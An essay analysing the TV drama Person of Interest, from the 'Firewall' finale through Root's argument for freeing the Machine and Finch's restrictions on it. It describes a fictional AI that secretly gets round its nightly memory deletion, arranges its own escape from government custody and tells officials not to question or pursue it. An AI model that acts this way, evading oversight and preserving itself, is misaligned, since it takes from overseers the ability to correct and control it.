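# Person of Interest's "Firewall" and Root's devotion to the Machine

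## The Machine and the finale "Firewall" (September 2011 to May 2012)

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama that CBS broadcast in five seasons between September 2011 and June 2016. Jonathan Nolan, who had co-written the film *The Dark Knight*, created the series and ran it with the writer Greg Plageman. It is about a fictional artificial intelligence, the Machine, which watches everyone to predict planned violence. In "Firewall", the finale of the first season, a hacker known as Root kidnaps Harold Finch, who built the Machine. In later seasons she argues for freeing the Machine from the limits Finch put on it, and eventually worships it.

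Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive programmer, builds the Machine for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while his business partner Nathan Ingram deals with the officials. The Machine takes in feeds from the National Security Agency (NSA) along with phone calls, emails, payments, location data and camera footage. Smithsonian Magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* points out that it works through the phone networks, satellites and cameras that people already use. It normally gives only the social security number of someone about to be involved in a violent crime. Relevant numbers concern terrorism, and the Machine inserts them into FBI or NSA reports without any sign of where they came from. It also keeps a list of irrelevant numbers, which concern ordinary crimes, and deletes that list every night at midnight, according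 to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*.

Nobody can question the Machine further. In a flashback in the episode "Super", which IMDb's *Person of Interest (TV Series)* quotes, Ingram, who is charging one dollar for the Machine, tells two officials that its operating system is a black box. Denton Weeks wants to point the Machine at a target of his choosing, while Alicia Corwin objects that the government is taking on software it "can't inspect, can't control or modify". Ingram argues that if no human sees what the Machine sees, it has not violated anyone's Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. He adds that he would rather have the Machine watch his every move than have someone like Weeks do it.

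Finch also has a security reason. In "No Good Deed", the episode before the finale, Ingram asks what they will do if the government misuses the Machine, and Finch replies that they must trust it, because a back door could compromise it. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: No Good Deed* (2024) recounts that Ingram secretly installs one anyway, under the name "Contingency". After Ingram's death, Finch uses that back door to receive the irrelevant numbers. He hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer, and the two try to stop the crimes from an abandoned library. The Machine doesn't indicate whether a number belongs to a victim or a perpetrator, so they begin each case without knowing.

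### Root's first contest with Finch

Root enters the series in "Root Cause", the thirteenth episode, in February 2012, as an unseen hacker for hire. Pete Matheson, a congressman's campaign manager, hires her to frame Scott Powell, an unemployed family man, for the congressman's assassination. She plants evidence on Powell's laptop, and Finch looks for whoever put it there.

He finds what looks like a weak point in the other hacker's firewall, the barrier that keeps outsiders off a network, but it is bait. By the time he realizes this, Root is inside his system, and he has to shut down all his computers and phones, tell Reese to do the same and leave the library. He then wins the case by cruder means, with the help of Zoe Morgan, a professional fixer whom he and Reese helped in an earlier episode. She offers to find Powell for Matheson, which rattles him enough that he contacts the hacker.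 Finch records the call and emails it to the police, who release Powell.

So Root loses the job, but according to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: Root Cause* (2024), Finch cannot trace her and his security remains compromised. In the last scene a chat message appears on his laptop. She introduces herself as Root, which on many computer systems is the name of the account with unrestricted control, tells him he was a worthy opponent and promises that they will meet again. She also calls him "Harold". The reviewer in Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest: Root Cause* (2012) "literally got the chills" at that. The reaction is understandable, because Finch lives behind aliases and even Reese has had to investigate him to learn anything about him. Her use of his first name shows him that she has learned something about his identity as well as breaching his security. The episode leaves open whether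 she has also learned of the Machine.

### The plan in "Firewall"

CBS broadcast "Firewall" on 17 May 2012. Plageman and Nolan wrote the episode, and Richard J. Lewis directed it, as he had "Root Cause". For most of its length it looks like an ordinary case, and viewers only find out near the end that there was a plan. The plan is easier to follow in the order Root carries it out.

Root begins by inventing Caroline Turing (Amy Acker), a psychologist with rich and powerful clients. Turing's office is a fake, and there is little about her online. Finch notices the lack of information but is not troubled by it, because a therapist with such clients has good reason to be discreet. Keegan and Boys admitted in *Person of Interest 1.23 Review* that they accepted the same explanation. To supply a suspect, Root then blackmails a con man named Jimmy White into playing a menacing patient, "Hans Friedrickson",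 while the real Friedrickson is away on a business trip.

Next she anonymously pays HR, a ring of corrupt police officers and city politicians, to kill Turing. According to the Houston Press, $500,000 reached one councilman. The members of HR don't know that their client and their target are the same woman, and they make a serious attempt to kill her.

The Machine detects the plot and issues Turing's number. From then on, Root mostly has to act like a woman in danger. Reese copies her phone, watches her office and books himself in as a patient. When HR's men attack her in the street, he shoots his way out and takes her to a hotel, but on the way, cameras in a heavily surveilled part of Manhattan show his face to the FBI, which has recently begun to hunt him. FBI agents close in from the roof and HR plants a bomb on the floor below. SpoilerTV's *Person Of Interest* recap (2012) describes how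 Finch gets the pair out by hijacking a Homeland Security failsafe that cuts off every cell tower south of Canal Street. With the phones dead, neither team can reach its handlers, and HR cannot set off its bomb. Reese leads Turing to a service tunnel that comes out near the seaport, then turns back to hold off the gunmen. She walks on alone to where Finch is waiting in his car.

Root does not appear to have arranged the FBI's involvement, which comes from an older storyline, but it helps her. With Reese pinned down, Finch, who prefers to work from behind a screen, has to collect Root in person.

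The Machine makes no error. The contract on Turing's life is real, but Finch receives only her nine-digit number, not the reason she is in danger. Turing ordered the killing herself, which makes her both victim and perpetrator, but to Finch her number looks the same as an innocent psychologist's. He cannot check the evidence behind it because he built the Machine so that nobody could. If he could, he might have traced the payment to HR back to Turing, since Zoe Morgan gets into Turing's office late in the episode and finds a record of the transfer on her computer. Ingram had defended sealing the Machine as a way to protect citizens from officials like Weeks, but in this case the seal leaves Finch vulnerable to anyone who knows how he gets his work.

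The weakness lay in Finch and Reese's judgment as well as in the design. They know that a number can belong to a killer or a victim, and they usually start by keeping both possibilities open. This time, as The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* review observed, the idea that Turing might be the perpetrator "goes right out the window" when they see her photograph. Josie Kafka, in Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest: Firewall* (2012), thought that Root had manipulated Finch through his wish to help people from a distance and Reese through his inability to resist a woman in peril. They had been warned earlier in the season, when the crime boss Carl Elias fooled them by coming to them as a number in need of protection.

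HR's contract is enough to explain why the Machine issued Turing's number. In *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest': S01E23*, Mark Oshiro wondered whether the Machine had partly seen through the con and meant the number as a hint, since Turing would commit a murder by the end of the episode, but nothing on screen shows that the Machine knew more.

Root enjoys telling Reese who he is when he poses as her patient, though her plan hardly requires it. She says he sees the world differently from most people, with "a threat around every corner", and describes his abilities and motives with alarming accuracy while Finch, listening through Reese's earpiece, begs him not to give himself away. Later, in the hotel, with two armed groups after them, she withdraws her diagnosis of paranoia. Plageman told *The Hollywood Reporter* in October 2012 that the therapy scene was the toughest he had ever written,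 because both characters are lying about their identities while each tries to draw the other out. He called Root's closeness to the truth about Reese "as fun as it is unsettling for him", and it is more fun still for a viewer who knows who she is. Acker's performance gives no hint of Root's identity. Reviewers kicked themselves over the clue in her assumed surname, Turing, which is that of Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science.

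While searching the office, Zoe tries to use Turing's computer, but a program deletes the files and fills the screen with the word "root". She calls Reese and tells him that Turing had learned how he and Finch operated and had set everything up so that they would find her. How Root learned this remains unexplained.

### The argument in Finch's car

Corwin reaches Finch's car before Root does. After Ingram's death, Corwin left the government and moved to Green Bank, a small West Virginia town without mobile phones or wireless internet. In "No Good Deed" she listens through a long-range microphone as Finch tells a fugitive NSA analyst that the Machine exists and that he built it. Until then she had thought Ingram built it. In the finale she follows Finch, breaks into the library and sees the list of irrelevant numbers. Then she climbs into his car with a gun.

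Alicia Corwin tells Finch, "You created God," and wants him to help her shut the Machine down. Person of Interest Wiki's *Alicia M. Corwin* and the reviews together outline her argument. Ingram was frightened of what he and Finch had made, and Corwin believes that the Machine killed him. She thinks building it was hubris. She is tired of running, and she can feel it watching and listening as they speak.

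Finch defends the Machine without denying its power. He tells Corwin that she has been running from people they had both trusted, and that the Machine is not bad in itself, but the people they gave it to should never have had it. According to the wiki, Corwin admits that he is right but still thinks it is good that she found him first.

The season so far mostly supports Finch. The hit team that hunts the analyst in "No Good Deed" is made up of people acting on human orders to keep the Machine secret. The first season never shows how Ingram died, so Corwin's most serious charge rests only on her conviction. But Finch's answer helps him less than he seems to think. He did not trust the government either, which is why he sealed the Machine before handing it over. The seal worked, in that nobody in Washington can aim the Machine at a target, but officials are now prepared to kill to guard a system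 they cannot open. If the Machine attracts such people and such conduct, Corwin has a case for switching it off, whoever is to blame. Her old complaint that the government could not control or modify what it was buying also explains why she has come to Finch, since there is nobody else she could ask.

Finch never gets to reply. He also believes that Corwin paid HR to go after an innocent woman to get to him. Corwin has no idea what he is talking about, and a bullet from outside the car kills her.

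The shot briefly seems to prove Finch right, since a viewer will assume, as Keegan and Boys did, that the Machine's government minders have caught up with them. Then Turing appears, and she is the killer. She is a third party whom nobody ever gave the Machine. Corwin feared the Machine itself and Finch had just blamed the officials, but neither had allowed for someone like her when they argued in the car.

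In the finale, Root explains only her method. SpoilerTV reports that she tells Finch she put herself in danger and trusted him and Reese to save her. She then takes Finch away. She doesn't say she wants to free the Machine until the next episode, in September 2012. Corwin, not Root, calls the Machine a god, and gives that as a reason to turn it off.

Reviewers guessed at Root's motive. The Houston Press wrote that she wants access to the Machine, which was a fair guess. Keegan and Boys recalled Finch's repeated warnings about the Machine falling into the wrong hands, and saw it now within reach of someone "completely amoral". Oshiro felt sure that she wanted something connected with the Machine, briefly considered revenge for "Root Cause", and gave up guessing. Her actions establish only that she wanted the Machine's builder alive and was willing to kill to get him.

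### The ringing payphone

Reese reaches the meeting place and finds Corwin's body but not Finch. When his search fails, he walks up to a street camera seen in the pilot and speaks to the Machine. He tells it that Finch is in danger because Finch was working for it, so it is going to help get him back. The picture switches to the Machine's view of the street, which displays an error message that continuity of operations is compromised and the Machine is evaluating options. A payphone near Reese starts to ring, and the season ends as he picks it up.

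For 22 episodes the Machine has watched and issued numbers, and only Finch has dealt with it. In the previous episode, Reese asked Finch how the numbers arrive and what would become of their work if something happened to him, and Finch said only that he had a contingency. Now the Machine seems to have heard a request from Reese, weighed it and called him back. If so, this is the first sign that it may act on its own.

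In May 2012, reviewers could only guess what the call to Reese meant. SpoilerTV's reviewer first thought that the Machine had begun talking to Reese in order to save Finch, then considered the duller possibility that the error message meant only that Finch was missing and that somebody else had made the call. The Houston Press asked whether the Machine was self-aware. Kafka asked whether it was just a machine or whether there was "a person behind it", and whether that mattered.

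The ringing phone could be a routine that Finch wrote for the day he disappeared, which would not require the Machine to be self-aware. A careful engineer might well have written one, and the series had already hinted at it. According to the wiki, the list of processes shown when the Machine starts up in "No Good Deed" includes "continuity-of-operations protocols". Finch's remark about a contingency also suggests such a routine. The error message fits this explanation well, although a machine that evaluates options has at least some choice.

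### Reception in 2012

An estimated 13.47 million people watched the first American broadcast, up from 12.96 million for "No Good Deed", making it CBS's most-watched programme that night. The reviews were good but not ecstatic. Matt Fowler of IGN gave the episode 8.5 out of 10. Apart from the revelation about Root, his favourite moment was when the police detectives Joss Carter and Lionel Fusco discover that they have both been secretly helping Reese and Finch. Phil Dyess-Nugent of The A.V. Club, who gave the episode a B+, was also most thrilled by Carter and Fusco, and called Fusco the heart of the show.

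Dyess-Nugent wrote that the programme's statements about security and privacy seldom felt like more than filler between fights, and he attributed its appeal to atmosphere and paranoia. Kafka gave the finale three out of four and said that a few more big ideas, and a little more of Amy Acker, might turn a series she liked into one she loved.

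## Root argues for freeing the Machine and Finch defends its limits (September 2012 to May 2013)

In "The Contingency", which CBS broadcast on 27 September 2012, a computerised voice on the payphone recites nine words to Reese, beginning with "Uncertainty", "Romeo" and "Kilo". Back in the library, he works out that the words form three groups, each giving a word from a book's title and its author's initials. He then finds that the three books' shelf numbers form a social security number. It belongs to Leon Tao, who has stolen $8 million from the Aryan Brotherhood and has never heard of Finch. So Finch wrote the call routine in advance to hand his work on to Reese, not to get himself rescued.

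Reese won't accept this. He stands in front of a street camera and tells the Machine that he will stop saving people unless it helps him find his friend. It gives him a second number, which belongs to Hanna Frey, a Texas girl who disappeared in 1991. Finch's routine can hardly explain this second number. According to SpoilerTV, Reese has challenged the Machine to find a loophole in its rules, and it seems to have found one, since it still gives him only a number.

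### Root's argument

Root has meanwhile driven Finch to Delaware, and on the way to Maryland she explains herself. People are not to blame for the stupid and selfish things they do, she says, because nobody designed them. They are an accident, "just bad code". The Machine is perfect, rational and beautiful because somebody did design it. Finch objects that he built a system and nothing more. Her answer, with the steps she leaves unspoken filled in, runs as follows:

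1. Anything that understands human behaviour must be at least as intelligent as a human.
2. The Machine understands human behaviour.
3. It is therefore an intelligence, and a living one.
4. Finch took away its voice, caged it and handed it to corrupt people.
5. It is wrong to treat a living mind like that.
6. Somebody should therefore set the Machine free.

She reaches the conclusion only later in the episode, when she tells Finch that she wants to free the Machine, not control it.

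Root reasons that the Machine must understand people to predict them, that it is therefore intelligent, and that it is therefore alive. The Machine has to tell the one person who is planning a murder from the thousands who only talk about it, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some grasp of what people want and intend. Some predictions don't require this, since an insurer can forecast how many drivers will crash next year from their ages and past claims without understanding any of them. The writers came to agree with Root that the Machine's predictions do. According to Person of Interest Wiki, they later gave the Machine a line saying that to predict people "you have to truly understand them". Root's other steps don't necessarily follow, because a system could read people well and be hopeless at everything else, and it could work out what frightens someone without being able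 to feel fear.

Root's own evidence is also weaker than she thinks. The A.V. Club explains that the Machine first caught her attention by foiling one of her plans, which she was sure no human could do. But in "Root Cause" the Machine only supplied a number, and people foiled the plan.

Even if the Machine is as intelligent as Root says, that doesn't settle whether anyone owes it anything. People usually base moral standing on the capacity to suffer or on having interests, not on intelligence, which is why they grant it to a baby but not to a chess program. In September 2012 there is little sign that the Machine suffers. Root's argument from intelligence is also hard to reconcile with how she treats people, because if human-level intelligence makes it wrong to cage the Machine, it should also make it wrong to harm humans. She has already shot Corwin, and in this episode she drugs a stranger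 in a restaurant to get her phone. She tells Finch that she doesn't enjoy killing people but doesn't feel very bad about it.

Root could reply that what matters is good design, which humans lack. But Finch designed the Machine's limits too, and for the same purpose as the code she admires. She might say that he made the mind first and damaged it afterwards, which the episode's flashbacks partly support. But then being designed doesn't guarantee that something is good, and she is just keeping the parts of Finch's work that she likes. It is also odd that a human, one of the accidents she looks down on, produced something perfect.

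The last step is the most dangerous. Wrongful imprisonment is normally a good reason to release someone, partly because people know roughly what a released prisoner can do and the police can deal with it. Nobody knows what the Machine would do, and nobody could confine it again. Quarantine is a closer comparison. Health officers confine people who have done nothing wrong because of the harm they might cause, but owe them the mildest confinement that will work. By that standard, Finch might owe the Machine the ability to speak, or better keepers, well before he owed it complete freedom. The officials' corruption is only a reason to take the Machine away from them.

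Root does not say what freedom would involve. A viewer commenting at Doux Reviews wondered whether she meant the Machine would be free to act on its own or "free for someone like her to use however she wants".

### Finch's reply, and a game of blackjack

Finch tells her that he shut everyone out to protect the Machine from himself and from people like the two of them, more than from the people he gave it to. He fears what they would do if they controlled it. He does not answer her argument point by point. TV Obsessive describes his principle as the belief that power on this scale "could not be trusted to anyone".

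To his credit, Finch includes himself. But he responds as if Root wanted to control the Machine, and she says she doesn't. If the danger is human control, freeing the Machine would prevent that at least as well as sealing it off. His reply justifies locking people out, but not the rules that restrict the Machine itself. He has a different reason for those rules, which goes back to 2003.

The Machine first runs on 1 January 2002, when it identifies Finch through a camera as its admin. On its 47th day he has it track him through a crowd, and it does better than he expected. On the 614th he takes it to the Versailles casino in Atlantic City to play blackjack, in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The Machine watches the table, calculates the odds and texts him the best move. It loses at first, then corrects its strategy, and Finch wins $250,000, which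 he loses again on purpose. (A mind that has to learn from its losses is not quite the flawless thing Root describes.)

The next day Finch's phone keeps showing the word "STAY", the blackjack term for taking no more cards. He takes it for a bug, but the Machine has foreseen a car accident and is telling him to stay where he is. He escapes, and the driver dies. Finch rebukes the Machine because he built it to protect everyone, not him, and he programs ground rules to stop it from doing this again. Root has been wondering why the Machine did not protect Finch from her, and these rules are the reason.

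The incident gives some support to both Root and Finch. Nobody had asked the Machine to guard Finch, yet it used a word from a card game to save his life. That goes well beyond calculating odds, and anyone inclined to see a mind in the Machine will see one here. But it used its abilities to protect its favourite, and as far as the episode shows, it sent the driver no message. A system that can watch everybody and cares most about one man would be alarming however good he was, so Finch's rule against favouritism seems sound to me.

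The rule also has a drawback, since it would have left Finch as Root's captive if Reese had not bargained with the Machine through a street camera. Another commenter at Doux Reviews called Finch's restrictions "basically a lobotomy". That is too strong for this rule, which changes whom the Machine may favour but not how it reasons. However, Finch has imposed a harsher limit that he does not mention to Root.

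### "Bad Code" and the test of Denton Weeks

In "Bad Code", broadcast on 4 October 2012, the number that Reese bargained for takes him and Carter to Bishop, Texas. They assume that the missing Hanna Frey grew up to be Root, but Root is Hanna's younger friend, Samantha Groves. One night, after Hanna left the town library, Samantha saw a man named Trent Russell abduct her. Russell murdered Hanna. Samantha told the librarian, who was close to Russell and called her a liar. According to TV Tropes' *Bad Code*, Samantha later moved money from a drug cartel's account into a joint account in Russell's and Hanna's names, then made sure the cartel found out. Every year on the anniversary, she posts the librarian a copy of *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel Hanna had recommended to her, about a man who becomes highly intelligent through surgery and then loses that intelligence.

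Finch guesses that some childhood injury lies behind Root's opinion of people. Root finds this funny and tells him, "That is so sweet," as quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Bad Code*. The reviewer at Doux Reviews believed her, but a reader objected that losing her only friend and facing abuse when she reported it was surely a trauma. Either way, the origin of her belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Her conduct is more direct evidence against it. She evidently did not regard Hanna as faulty code, since she spent years avenging her and, at the end of the episode, phones Reese to thank him for finding Hanna's body.

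Root holds Denton Weeks captive in Maryland. He once wanted to direct the Machine himself. She lured him there with a text from his lover's phone, which she stole in the restaurant. She tortures him in front of Finch, using a technique Weeks had authorised against terrorism suspects, and predicts that Finch's "bad code" will make him give up the Machine to save himself.

Then Root leaves Weeks and Finch alone, tied up. Weeks persuades Finch to help him get loose. When Root comes back, Weeks surprises her, takes her gun and appears to beat her unconscious. He asks Finch to confirm that nobody can alter the Machine without reaching its hardware. Finch does, and Weeks apologises, points the gun at him and pulls the trigger, but Root has left it unloaded. She gets up, stuns Weeks with a taser and tells Finch that this is what she meant. After questioning Weeks again, she kills him.

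This is worthless as an experiment on humanity, because Root picked a man whose record she already knew, tortured him and handed him a weapon. She also had another use for the trick, since two men who thought they had won were likely to talk freely about the Machine. Weeks's motive is also unclear. Doux Reviews asked whether he wanted Finch dead to keep the Machine's secrets from Root, and he insists in the episode that she must not get access to it. If so, he was being ruthless in what he took to be his duty, which is bad but is not the blind malfunction Root has in mind. Person of Interest Wiki defines bad code in her sense as a person who is evil and cannot change, and Weeks's behavior in one afternoon cannot show that he was unable to change.

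The incident with Weeks can show that this particular official would kill an unarmed ally. That supports Finch, who sealed the Machine because he expected people to behave badly around it. Root also overlooks Finch's own conduct. He was a captive under threat as well, and he untied somebody he had good reason to distrust. Reese, whom she dismisses as Finch's "knuckle-dragging friend", has crossed half the country to find him. TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Review* (2012) took Reese as proof of Finch's point, the "good code" in contrast to Weeks. If Root means that everyone is bad code, one person like Reese is enough to refute her.

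Finch tells her that she is worse than Weeks and that he would rather die than give her the Machine. He leaves Reese a coded clue on the telephone, and Reese catches up with them at a railway station. Root tries to shoot a bystander there, but Finch spoils her aim, and she escapes. Her idea stays with Finch, who uses the phrase "bad code" himself two episodes later, in "Triggerman", when he argues against protecting a hired killer.

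### The nightly deletion

Root returns at the end of the season. By then Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company run by the former British spy John Greer, has infected the Machine with a virus, and numbers arrive late or not at all. In "Zero Day", broadcast on 2 May 2013, one of the last numbers belongs to Ernest Thornhill, a businessman who is buying up New York's payphones. Root forces Finch to help her by threatening Grace Hendricks, his fiancée, who thinks he is dead, and they break into Thornhill's company.

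Thornhill is a person the Machine made up. It hired his employees online, and they type strings of characters that mean nothing to them. Finch explains that the Machine had "imprinted" on him, like a child on a parent, so he programmed it to delete its memories and its identity every midnight. Root tells him that he "killed it every night." Mark Watches (2017) points out that only the numbers survive, because the Machine sends them before the deletion begins. To get around the deletion, the Machine prints out its memories in code each night and has the employees type them back in the next day.

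Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* found Root's anger reasonable and thought that she "isn't quite as wrong as we thought before". The reviewer at Doux Reviews compared her to an activist who frees laboratory monkeys, but thought freeing monkeys made much more sense. Readers there had practical doubts. One calculated that one terabyte would fill more than 200 million pages and keep about two million typists busy day and night. Others suggested that the Machine saved only the essentials, like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes. Another asked how the Machine would know to look for notes after a complete deletion. The deletion can't be complete, since a system with one day's records could hardly spot a plot that took months to prepare. The most plausible explanation is that Finch erased what the Machine had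 become and left the data it needed for work.

Whether that amounts to killing depends on what makes someone the same person from one day to the next. If memory does, as John Locke argued, Root has a strong case. If identity depends on something more that survives the night, "amnesia" is a better word, though inflicting it on someone every day is still unkind. The printing scheme also fills the largest gap in Root's argument from the previous September, because the Machine now has what looks very much like an interest of its own in remembering, and has gone to considerable trouble to keep its memories.

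Finch's view has changed too. He had called the Machine just a machine, but he now concedes that the truth lies "somewhere in the middle" between a machine and a life. He could hardly deny that it had an identity, since he would not have needed to erase one that didn't exist. His worry about attachment is still partly justified, because a surveillance system that favours its maker is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. But the deletion did not work as a safeguard, because it gave the Machine a reason to secretly acquire a false name and a payroll.

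### How the Machine gets free

When the virus's countdown ends, the Machine will crash and ring a payphone in the New York Public Library, giving whoever answers unrestricted access for 24 hours. Root calls this "God mode", which "gives the admin full access to all of its data", according to a line recorded in Person of Interest Wiki's *List of Episodes with a Title Drop*. It is a strange feature for Finch to have built, since he refused Ingram a back door. Doux Reviews called it "a stupid plan" because it relied on nobody else finding out and on Finch getting to the phone in time. Greer has found out, and his men are waiting.

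Finch and Root reach the phone first. She answers, but he has split the line so that Reese, on another floor, also gets the call. In "God Mode", the season finale of 9 May 2013, Root and Reese both have access to the Machine for a day. It gives Reese the positions of gunmen as hours on a clock face. Root asks for tones instead, and shoots two men through a closed door. When Finch needs new glasses, she has the Machine find a passer-by with the same prescription and steals his. Root says she doesn't want control, but she takes to it quickly. Reese wants to find Finch, but the Machine keeps interrupting his pursuit to send him to people in danger, including a couple whose wedding a jilted man is about to attack.

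Root tracks down Lawrence Szilard, the last living engineer from the team that reassembled the Machine for the government. According to MetaFilter, she hints at harm to his daughter, but he is willing to help free the Machine anyway. A government sniper shoots him before he can tell her where it is. Finch then offers to take her to the Machine himself, at a nuclear site at Hanford in Washington state. Her access expires at the vault door, so she forces an engineer at gunpoint to open it and tells Finch it is time to meet God. Inside, they find a caretaker at a table and some loose wires.

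TV Tropes' *God Mode* opens with Finch telling Root, "You said you wanted to set The Machine free. I already did." Root doesn't believe him and is about to shoot him when Reese arrives with Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin. Shaw shoots Root in the shoulder.

Finch had built the Machine to accept changes to its programming only while it was under attack. He expected someone to attack it eventually, so he wrote code to change it when that happened. He released this code on a laptop, which passed through China and eventually reached Decima. Greer's people built their virus on the code without knowing that it contained a second virus, which gave the Machine the freedom to protect itself. The Machine then arranged its own removal. The caretaker got a telephone order in the voice of his superior, the official known as Special Counsel, and shipped the hardware out piece by piece so that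 the Machine never stopped running. Finch admits to Reese that he had only hoped the vault would be empty.

The flashbacks explain why Finch did it. In 2010 he discovered that Ingram was using the back door to save people on the irrelevant list, and closed it. The next number to come up was Ingram's, and nobody saw it. Ingram was about to talk to a reporter, and to silence him the government let a suicide bomber it had already captured blow up a ferry terminal. The Machine had foreseen the murder, but Finch's restriction kept the warning from anyone who could have acted on it, so Corwin was wrong to think that the Machine killed Ingram. The government was also killing the engineers who had worked on the Machine, and Finch concluded that he had given it to the wrong people.

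Finch thus reaches Root's conclusion for a different reason. She wanted the Machine free because she saw it as a wronged mind. He freed it because he believed no human being was fit to own it, as he had told her in "The Contingency", and the same belief had led him to seal it. Root had ignored the problem of what a free Machine would do, and Finch released it without knowing, although he had spent years teaching it and knew it far better than she did. He also released it secretly, which harmed other people. The mission to recover the laptop kept Reese in China when he might have saved Jessica, the woman he loved, from being murdered. Finch apologises to him for it, and Reese does not hold him responsible.

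When Special Counsel demands the Machine back, Finch says that it now controls itself and will send numbers if it wants to. None come for several days. Then a payphone rings while Finch and Reese are walking the dog, and the government also receives a relevant number. It is encouraging that the Machine continues this work when nobody can compel it to, although a few days is a short trial.

Root, meanwhile, is in a psychiatric hospital. She had been almost catatonic since the vault turned out to be empty. She had got what she wanted from a man she'd been about to shoot, but not the meeting she had hoped for. A payphone on her corridor rings, and the Machine asks her, as it did in the library, "Can you hear me?" She says, "Absolutely." In the library it would have spoken to anyone who picked up, but this time it has sought her out. Josie Kafka, commenting at Doux Reviews, was struck that a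 Machine free to choose "seems to be choosing Root". TV Obsessive suggests it may have wanted to reform her, to gain a fanatically loyal helper or to form some real connection with a person, and suspects a bit of all three.

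## Root serves a Machine that is free (September 2013 to June 2016)

The third season began in September 2013 with Root still in Stoneridge, the psychiatric hospital where Finch and Reese had left her. Her psychiatrist, Ronald Carmichael, thinks the voice she hears is a delusion. In "Liberty" he bans her from the telephone, and when he finds his missing phone in her pocket, he puts her in solitary confinement. She tells him that God is 11 years old and was born in Manhattan on New Year's Day 2002, the day the Machine first ran. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, she adds that this god has chosen her without yet saying why, and that she is scared of what will happen. Carmichael hears Root and the Machine arguing about whether she will kill him.

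A year earlier, Root had thought of the Machine as a prisoner who needed her. Now it is free and she works for it. She is not used to discussing a murder with anyone whose opinion she respects, but she has to discuss one with the Machine. She still has a low opinion of people, and tells Carmichael that he is only the 43rd smartest person in the building.

The Machine has doubts about Root too, and viewers see its estimates of what may follow from using her. It puts the chance of making her its "analog interface", the human who speaks and acts for it, at 28 per cent, and expects a significant risk of her capture or death if it does. If she commits the murder she is threatening, it sees a 12 per cent chance of events that end in the death of its admin, Finch. It thinks a global nuclear war is more likely than Root marrying or having a child. It has no figure for the chance of successfully "retasking"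 her, so it recruits a killer without knowing whether it can change her. The estimates also leave unclear why it objects to the killing, since it could be protecting Finch and care nothing about Carmichael.

"Lady Killer", in October, is better evidence that the Machine wants her to stop killing. A government assassin named Hersh comes to the hospital for Root, who escapes after an anaesthetic in the air conditioning knocks out the guards. She shoots Hersh on the Machine's directions and considers killing him, but the Machine tells her not to, and she doesn't. Because she spared him, Hersh is able to shoot her in the arm and capture her three months later.

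### Captivity and torture

Before that, the Machine sends Root to rescue a defector from Vigilance, a violent group opposed to surveillance, and she drugs and kidnaps Shaw to get her help. When the job is done, Shaw knocks her out, and Finch himself locks her in a room in the library, cut off from the Machine's signals. Root warns him that the Machine will be angry. He asks whether she has considered that it might want her there, and she has no answer.

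Finch tells Root, as Carmichael did, that her confinement is for her own good. He has better reasons than Carmichael, since he watched her torture Weeks and she has threatened Grace. But she soon gives him some reason to reconsider. After a corrupt policeman murders Carter, Reese goes after the killer, and Finch lets Root out because nobody else can find Reese. She leads the team to him and then chooses to stay in the library, although she could presumably have run.

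In "Aletheia", broadcast in January 2014, she breaks out to save Finch and Shaw from execution by Control, the official who runs the government's side of the Machine's work. Control's men catch Root instead. To find out how to reach the Machine, Control alternately injects her with a barbiturate to put her under and an amphetamine to wake her, which would eventually stop her heart. Root admits that she is the interface. Control then cuts a bone out of her right ear without anaesthetic, leaving her deaf in that ear.

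The Machine has been talking to Root all along through Control's phone, in Morse code pitched too high for a woman of Control's age to hear. A decoded version on MetaFilter begins with "sorry" and then describes Control's sweating and racing heart. Root steals a knife from Control's pocket, gets free and holds the knife to Control's head. She asks the Machine what to do and speaks its answer aloud.

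Gizmodo's *The Machine speaks on Person of Interest* found that answer both beautiful and frightening. When Control claims that the Machine belongs to her, it replies that she belongs to it and that it guards her. It orders her to trust it and says, "Do not question my judgements, do not pursue me or my agents." When Control asks what it wants, it says it wants to save her. Gizmodo called the demand not to be questioned "always a bad sign in an omniscient entity" and wondered how much of the speech was Root's own interpretation. Root's part in the speech makes it hard to use as evidence. The Machine's conduct is easier to interpret, since Root leaves the room without killing Control, who has just tortured her.

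Root has lost the hearing in one ear but is delighted. "Isn't she the best?" she asks Control. The Machine apologised for her suffering, but it had foreseen something like it in the hospital and used her anyway. This scene could support concerns about what devotion was doing to Root.

### Cyrus Wells and the processor

Two months later, "/" gives a different impression. The Machine sends Root to protect Cyrus Wells, a janitor who believes everything that happens to him is part of a greater plan. He used to be rich. In 2009 somebody paid Root to send a gunman to the office where he worked with two college friends. Both friends died, and Cyrus spent ten weeks in intensive care. He tells Root about the shooting without knowing that she arranged it.

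Decima wants Cyrus because his eye opens a retinal lock at a secret NSA laboratory. The laboratory holds a processor that could power Samaritan, the surveillance AI whose files Greer has stolen. Greer's men jam Root's link to the Machine and seize Cyrus. Root has Finch redesign part of a cochlear implant, an electronic hearing device, and blackmails a doctor into putting it in her head so that nobody can jam the link again. At the laboratory she has to choose between Cyrus and the processor. She has said that the whole team will die if Samaritan comes online, but she goes to help Cyrus, and Decima leaves with the processor.

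If Root served only the Machine's safety, she should have gone for the chip. She might still have been obeying, because the Machine gave Finch Cyrus's number just as she approached Cyrus, so it evidently wanted him alive. Either way, it is hard to imagine the woman who drove Finch to Maryland making the same choice. Guilt is part of her motive, and it makes little sense if she sees her victims as only bad code. She tells Finch that she is "one of the good guys now", a line that Doux Reviews put at the head of its review, but she lets Cyrus thank her and never tells him what she did.

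### Samaritan and its agents

Samaritan comes online in May 2014. Root can't prevent it, but she has planted seven servers that make it blind to seven people, including herself, Finch, Reese and Shaw. Person of Interest Wiki quotes her as saying that the mission "was never about winning. It was just about surviving." She also tells Finch that they lost their chance to stop Samaritan when they didn't kill Congressman Roger McCourt. If the Machine agrees with her about McCourt, its reasons for sparing Hersh and Control don't apply to everyone.

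When Samaritan asks Greer for his commands, Greer tells Samaritan to command him instead, according to MetaFilter. He openly does what Root had wanted somebody to do for the Machine. Both AIs are now free of human control, so freedom can't explain why Samaritan is so much worse.

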